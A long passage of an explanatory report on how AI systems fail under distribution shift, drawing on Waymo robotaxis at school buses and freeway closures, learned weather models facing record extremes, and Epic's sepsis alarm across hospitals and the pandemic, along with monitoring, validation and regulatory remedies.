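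Waymo's general safety record is much stronger. In its letter to Markey, the company reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the recall. If these figures are accurate, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers during school hours could increase overall danger, even if it prevented some illegal passes.

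But the averages are weak evidence about school buses, because encounters with them account for a tiny part of those miles. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's statement about exceeding human drivers around school buses does not claim that its cars already do so. The absence of collisions is limited evidence too. If none of the 24 passes in Austin led to a collision, the true chance of one could still be as high as 12% per pass, because at that rate 24 passes without a collision would happen about 5% of the time.

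A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The nine-year-old ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The collision did not involve a school bus, and NHTSA and NTSB are investigating it separately.

Waymo has not argued that its overall record excuses the violations. In an ABC News interview reported by Good Morning America, Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, said that people should not expect perfection, but that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars need to follow the rules.

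### Closed freeway construction zones

Waymo reacted differently when its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six such events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

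The causes overlap with those in the school bus case. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers an earlier recall in which cars also recognised a danger but responded wrongly. They detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down without stopping.

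As with the school buses, the first repair did not end the problem. The measures after Phoenix concerned planned closures, and the cars in the Bay Area entered closed areas in a different way. Unlike in the school bus case, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain while it looked for the cause. This restriction was already protecting road workers when Waymo filed the first version of the recall report with NHTSA on 17 June, before the remedy was fully in place. Waymo began to allow freeway driving again on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

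Waymo has not publicly explained why it would restrict freeway driving but not driving during school hours. One reason may be the amount of service it would lose, since the Austin district's request covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests narrower measures Waymo could have tried, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the bus-tracking apps to route cars away from school buses.

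The freeway remedy slows cars when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger even if the detection is uncertain. It also gives remote agents a larger role once a car has entered the zone, so its success will depend partly on whether the agents answer correctly.

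## Weather models facing extremes absent from their training data

Most learned weather models train on the same public archive, so researchers can look up the hottest day or deepest storm in it and test a model on something more extreme. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a street scene in Austin resembled anything in Waymo's training data, because most of that data is private. The evidence below comes from testing models on past weather, not from public warnings that failed.

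### How the two kinds of model work

A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, such as the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at points around the globe, and typically outputs the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the model and θ is the set of numerical values adjusted in training. The model takes its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. The usual training data are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many models use the years from 1979 to about 2017.

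A physics-based model also moves forward in steps, but it calculates each one from equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. These equations apply in the same way when weather breaks a historical record. A learned model needs far less computing and can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes relatively little compute to train, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm.

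The researchers made five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the model on each, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
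| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | All times with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | The same, but only for that ocean basin | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
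| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only for that ocean basin | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts per training set, using five copies of the model and 51 slightly different starting states. With full data or random removal, the predicted pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts. Without strong cyclones in the training data, it stayed above 980 hPa in all of them. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in that training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

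A forecaster would have had little reason to distrust these outputs, because they described a plausible Category 3 hurricane. The model also matched the other models on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem.

Training on storms from other basins helped a good deal. The model trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 test storms there would strengthen, and it did about as well as the model trained on the full data for 3 of them. This is better evidence than the North Atlantic result because the Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the removed cyclones, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic.

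Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released as moisture condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A model seems to need examples that develop in a similar way, not just ones with similarly low pressure.

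Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but the experiment tested only one. The strongest storms in its training data were also much weaker than those in the test. A model might forecast a storm better if it were only slightly beyond the training range.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024, a 100 by 100 kilometre area around Dubai received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest amount in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Yet GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and AIFS, an ECMWF model, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead.

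In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute GraphCast's successful forecast for Dubai to similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some with heavier rain, in its training data. They call this translocation, rather than extrapolation from weaker local storms. To test the explanation, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

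This is good evidence that the model's forecasts for Dubai depend on data from other regions. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if those storms were simply missing from the data, because the model learned a false upper limit from the altered data.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the learned models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A value counted as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though one heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring points.

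The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather combined, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times, with its largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The learned models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the model's output near the most extreme value in the training data. The error therefore grows as new records further exceed the old one. If the old record is 40°C and the model almost never outputs more than 40.5°C, it is half a degree too low on a 41°C day and 3.5 degrees too low on a 44°C day.

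But errors can also grow like this without any cap, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out. GraphCast learns by minimising squared error, which pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimise absolute error, which pushes theirs towards the median, but the two are the same for the bell curves in the following example. Suppose the temperature on a given day is μ + F + U, where μ is the normal temperature, F is the part that can be forecast and U is the part that cannot. A perfect forecast of the average is μ + F. Record days tend to be days when U happened to be high, so even this perfect forecast is usually too low on them. If F and U are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the average shortfall on days with temperature y is:

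shortfall = [variance of U / (variance of F + variance of U)] × (y − μ)

With a normal temperature of 30°C and variances of 16 for F and 4 for U, the shortfall is 2.2 degrees at 41°C and 2.8 degrees at 44°C. The formula does not include the training range, so one would expect errors to grow whether or not the model has a cap.

This argument does not fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of one possible outcome, not an average, so it should predict about the right number of records. But its random departures from the average are as likely to be too low as too high. If HRES had the same information as the learned models, its forecasts should have been just as far below the observed records on average.

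The choice of reference data may explain much of the rest. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice by checking the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, an estimate of the current weather produced partly with the same physics-based model as HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead checked all the 2020 forecasts against the same reference. On ERA5's temperature records, the learned models had smaller errors when that reference was ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors when it was the operational analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The case for a cap is therefore weak for temperature and somewhat stronger for wind, although averaging also smooths out sharp wind peaks.

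### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Several newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of possible forecasts. If 15 out of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the estimated probability of a new record is 30%. ECMWF also runs a physics-based ensemble, so researchers can compare two ensembles instead of comparing an average with a single simulation.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared that ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. The gap was smaller when the researchers checked the forecasts against weather stations, with 62% to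 63% of records exceeding every forecast in the physics-based ensemble and 50% to 52% for the learned ones.

Weather services usually correct the raw output of a physics-based model before they publish a forecast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as the learned models, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The Brier score is a fairer measure because it counts both misses and false alarms. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it does not. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, while the correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%.

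The second comparison, by Van Velthoven and colleagues, covers four learned ensembles and also looks at how far each record was broken. Its score reflects both the probability and the size of a record. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Only 28 cases were that extreme, however, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On the heat records that actually occurred, WeatherNext 2 did 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and on the 28 most extreme cases it did 18% worse. These results fit poorly with the low miss rates that Wessel and colleagues found, but the two teams used different reference data and grids.

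For wind, two of the four learned ensembles lost their advantage when forecasting the most extreme records ten days ahead, and a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

It is uncertain which weather records were broken. For heat in 2022, the ERA5 reanalysis contains 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

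On balance, learned ensembles now seem better than ECMWF's physics-based one at forecasting record heat, so the 2020 comparison is a poor guide to current models. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, which removed the strongest tropical storms from every region. A record for London may be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so a model trained on global data still has many examples of such heat.

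### Tropical cyclones in current forecasting

Learned models have also improved a great deal on cyclones, though less evenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast still tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble forecast them more accurately.

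Part of this weakness comes from the training data, because ERA5 understates the strongest winds. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the National Hurricane Center, part of the US weather agency NOAA, addressed this by training a model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones along with global weather data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The model also predicted intensity better than HAFS, NOAA's specialised high-resolution hurricane model. A version ran in real time during the 2025 season.

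Learned models can therefore forecast strong cyclones very well when their training data include strong cyclones with accurate winds. The researchers retrained the model for each test year on all data through the end of the previous year, so its success does not show that it could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

### Testing and training with extremes

The most direct safeguard is to withhold the most extreme examples from training and test the model on them before deployment, as in the cyclone experiment. This reveals failures that average scores don't show, but it takes a lot of computation. Each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so the 25 copies used about 700 processor-days, and newer models need more. Adjusting an existing model, as in the Dubai experiment, takes less computation but is less conclusive.

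If a test reveals a gap, developers can try to fill it by adding simulated extremes from physics-based climate models to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. These models can generate many plausible storms and heatwaves beyond the historical record. Giving rare events more weight in training does not help if the data contains no examples of them.

Researchers can also alter simulations of real storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions for a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered simulation, the storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms are only as realistic as the model that generates them, and a learned model trained on them could copy the generating model's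 errors.

### Why a range check can miss a failure

A forecasting service could also use software to flag input values outside the range of the training data. The check is easy to build, but it can miss a failure in several ways.

A forecast of an extreme event may start from normal conditions. In one part of the cyclone experiment, forecasts began a day before the storms reached 988 hPa, so the starting pressure was within the range of the training data. Checking the outputs would have helped little, because the model wrongly kept the storm close to that range. A check on later observations would have flagged the real storm once its pressure fell below 988 hPa, but forecasters would have lost a day of warning by then.

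Weather variables can also have values that are normal individually but unprecedented in combination. Before the Dubai storm, the southerly wind and the humidity were each within their local range, but their combination was unprecedented and carried an exceptional amount of moisture north. GraphCast handled it, but if a model had failed, checking each variable separately would have given no warning.

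A check against the worldwide range of pressures in the training data would not have flagged the strongest cyclones, because that data still included equally low pressures outside the tropics. A check that flagged any local record would probably go off almost constantly, because the 162,751 heat records of 2020 occurred over 732 forecast times, an average of about 222 places at a time.

More elaborate checks consider combinations of values, for example by testing whether a new state lies between states in the training data. With so many variables, this test is very hard to compute, and it may class nearly every new state as outside the training data.

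Models can also fail on events within their training range. Sun and colleagues examined five rainstorms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data contained similar storms with up to 126 mm, but GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm five days ahead. They attribute this partly to the model's tendency to smooth out small details, a problem that checking whether a storm falls within the training range cannot detect.

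Disagreement among an ensemble's forecasts may also warn of an error, but the forecasts can agree even when all of them are wrong. In the cyclone experiment, the model trained without strong cyclones produced 5,100 forecasts of the 20 storms, and none reached the lowest pressures observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

### Keeping a physics-based model running

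Flags for unusual inputs are unreliable, so a service that switches to a physics-based model only when a flag appears may switch too late or not at all. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel, so that forecasters can investigate whenever the two disagree, even if the inputs look normal.

A learned weather model can be safer to follow than a physics-based one. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast ECMWF's physics-based ensemble made 36 hours and 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. A service that fell back on the physics-based model would have underestimated the heat.

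Forecasters often compromise by averaging the models. Hurricane forecasters use weighted averages as their main guidance, and Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to such an average improved it substantially. But if one model forecasts 45°C and the other 41°C, an average of 43°C could hide the only correct warning, so forecasters also need to see the separate forecasts.

Closing the physics-based model to save money would remove the fallback. The learned models would also deteriorate, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), because they generally get their training data and starting conditions from physics-based systems. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a possible alternative that ECMWF is developing. It makes forecasts directly from observations and has begun to run in real time.

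## A hospital sepsis alarm that worked worse in new hospitals and in a pandemic

In sepsis, the body's severe reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis until it is well under way. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors sooner. Every 15 minutes the program uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

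### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic gave the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

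*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent test of the alarm. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays. Its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who got no alert) was 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

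Most patients do not have sepsis, so even a specificity of 83% produces many false alarms. At Michigan's rates, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis. The alarm catches 22 of these and misses 44. It also goes off in 17% of the other 934 stays, which makes 159 false alarms. Staff receive 181 alerts in total, and 88% of them are false.

That percentage changes with the patients, even if the model does not. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then:

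share of alerts that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to three other groups of 1,000 patients, with invented sepsis rates. The last column also assumes the patients without sepsis are sicker, so more of them have the fevers and abnormal blood results that raise the score.

| | Michigan, 2018–19 | Less sepsis | More sepsis | More sepsis, sicker patients |
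|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis | 6.6% | 2% | 15% | 15% |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| Cases caught | 22 | 7 | 50 | 50 |
| Cases missed | 44 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 159 | 167 | 145 | 255 |
| Alerts that are right | 12% | 4% | 26% | 16% |

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the original model was worse at telling patients with sepsis from other patients in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A large specialist hospital should therefore expect results closer to those in the last column, even though, going by the third column, an alarm should be most useful where sepsis is common.

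### How much of the gap came from the hospital

Part of the difference between Epic's AUC and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis and its timing, rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to the federal government's and discarded scores from after the intervention. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, only based on different definitions.

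The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise partly because a doctor already suspected an infection and had prescribed them. A later Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the typical alert in two Houston emergency departments had a lead time of zero minutes.

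Epic objected in 2021 that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the alarm already missed 67% of cases at 6 and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold.

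Epic also said the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed. Those patients could have benefited, but staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

Testing one model with one definition in several places gives better evidence that hospitals differ. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the original model this way in four health systems, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance.

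### Alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. This was three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. To find out whether alerts had increased, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted them in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

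| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many relatively healthy patients were missing from the wards. Their absence could raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share would have been 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, a new kind of patient, or changes in how staff tested and treated people.

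In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the Michigan alerts "spurious" and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision. Their explanation is plausible, since a feverish patient in April 2020 was much more likely to have a virus than one a year earlier. This would be both a concept shift and a covariate shift. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their count cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. They point out that even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

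Despite this uncertainty, there was a reasonable case for switching off the alarm. It had caught only a third of sepsis cases, according to Michigan's earlier figures, and the hospital was short of staff time. The shutdown was also temporary, and Michigan resumed using the original model before moving to Epic's new version.

### Changed patients and changed practice

A hospital's data can change because different patients arrive or because staff treat the same patients differently. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) lists local clinical practice among the reasons a model that does well in one hospital can fail in another.

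Suppose a hospital starts giving preventive antibiotics before more kinds of surgery. Its patients are no sicker, but a model that treats antibiotics as a warning sign will give many of them higher scores. If the hospital instead opens a cancer ward, scores may also rise, but because the patients are at greater risk. A chart of daily alerts could look the same in both cases.

To tell a change in patients from a change in practice, the hospital can compare measurements that depend mostly on the patient, such as temperature and blood pressure, with records of staff decisions. If temperatures are stable but antibiotic orders have doubled, practice has probably changed. The hospital can also check how often doctors order a blood test for patients with the same temperature. During the pandemic both kinds of change happened within weeks, and the published counts are not enough to separate them.

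Finlayson and colleagues also include changes in technology, such as a software update that alters what a field in the record means. If an input's meaning has changed, engineers need to redefine the input or retrain the model, but a new threshold may be enough if sepsis has only become more or less common.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted risk factors, and each hospital system can train the model on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

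Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It outperformed the original at every site. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's. The 2021 figures therefore describe an older version, but many hospitals were still using it four years later.

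Results still varied between hospitals, even though each had trained the model on its own data:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerts that are right | Sepsis patients left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
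| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. The alarm cannot warn anyone about these patients, and counting them as missed lowers the 60% at Michigan to about 42%.

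The model did better where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where almost all patients are very ill and therefore harder for the model to tell apart.

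In their main comparison, the same model on the same 198,494 encounters had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Differences in definition probably also explain part of the old disagreement between Epic and Michigan.

The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the four-system study, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the model had to flag sepsis before the doctor first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues' results are mixed. By the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, but a measure of how often high scores were right improved. Their summary reports no significant loss of performance before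 clinicians recognised sepsis, which is too generous given the fall in AUC.

When the meta-analysis appeared, Epic replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has built-in local training, Vaidya reported for TechTarget. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate models locally. The reply is fair about the current model but does little for hospitals that still use the first version.

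### Effects on patients

Whether an alarm helps patients depends on how quickly and how well staff respond, as well as on its accuracy. MetroHealth tested the original model in its emergency department by randomly choosing whether each patient's alerts were shown to staff or silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis.

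*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the typical patient in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. These are worthwhile benefits from a model with mediocre accuracy. However, the alert also went to a pharmacist, so part of the benefit may have come from having a second person follow up on the antibiotics. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic nursing director told Healthcare IT News that the trial ended early because the team's workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to exaggerate the benefit.

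Evidence that the alarm reduces deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues describe a study at another hospital in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after the hospital introduced the original alarm. But the study compared the periods before and after the introduction, and it identified sepsis from billing codes. An alarm that leads staff to diagnose more mild cases lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if it saves no one.

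Reviews of sepsis alarms in general disagree on whether the alarms reduce deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, while a review for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, concluded that the evidence does not show that specific sepsis prediction tools reduce adult deaths. Neither 2026 study of the second version measured whether it improves patients' health, and both call for research on this.

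### Monitoring for drift

Counting alerts is the fastest check because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Suppose 9% of a hospital's 400 patients normally trigger an alert each day, for a total of 36 alerts. If patients trigger alerts independently, chance typically moves the total by about six either way. A rise to 21% would mean 84 alerts, far too many to be chance. In the 24-hospital study, the share had already reached 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case, so a daily count could probably have prompted questions before the nurses' complaints did. But a count cannot show whether the alerts are right, and it can stay level while accuracy falls.

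A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that about 20 out of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20% develop sepsis. The AUC does not measure this. Doubling every patient's stated risk would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but many more of them would cross the alert threshold. At Mass General Brigham, the average gap between the second version's scores, read as percentages, and the observed risk was about 5 percentage points. That gap is large given that only 2.9% of patients have sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

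Calibration and the AUC can be checked only once patients' outcomes are known. The four-system study defines sepsis by a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ damage, which can take days to appear in the record. Counting deaths within 30 days takes longer. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift, but their data ran only from mid-March to the end of August. That period missed most of the winter, when flu and other infections change who comes to hospital.

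Treatment prompted by an alarm also distorts the alarm's measured accuracy, making it look either worse or better than it is. Suppose the alarm flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors treat five of them soon enough to prevent organ damage, only 15 cases appear in the records, and five useful alerts count as false. But the alarm may also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. Those patients would then meet the definition of sepsis, and ten false alarms would count as correct. The records would contain 25 cases, and the alarm would look more accurate than it is. A model retrained on these records would be trained on both kinds of wrong label.

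Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced. But the old version had already been prompting orders, so the comparison would not reveal a distortion that both versions caused.

A hospital can avoid the problem by first running the model without showing staff its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. Once the alarm is in use, the hospital would have to silence it for some randomly chosen patients, as in the MetroHealth trial. Silencing it this way measures both accuracy and benefit cleanly, but it withholds warnings that may help patients, which is hard to defend once staff rely on those warnings.

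**Local validation.** A silent test also lets a hospital choose its own threshold and check that the model reads the hospital's records correctly. Small hospitals may struggle to do this because they have few sepsis cases, which makes the result less precise. A hospital needs about 370 cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 102 cases in five and a half months, so together they would need about 20 months to reach 370. By then the patients, the staff's habits or the model itself might have changed. Pooling data from similar hospitals would be faster but would hide some of the local differences that the test is meant to find.

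Finlayson and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, which is to give doctors and nurses an easy way to report an AI system's odd behaviour to a committee with the authority to act. Michigan's experience supports this, because nurses noticed the problem in April 2020 and the committee could switch off the alarm without first proving what had caused it.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining is a common remedy for drift, but regulation could discourage it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a particular version of a medical device, and the manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required a new review, manufacturers might leave an outdated model in use.

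Congress addressed this in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. The changes may differ from one hospital to another.

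A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining every year on data from a hospital's recent patients. It could require the new version to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases in data withheld from training, be correct in at least 20% of its alerts, and do no worse than the old version for any age group. If the new version failed any of these tests, the hospital would keep the old one. Using the model to predict heart failure would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

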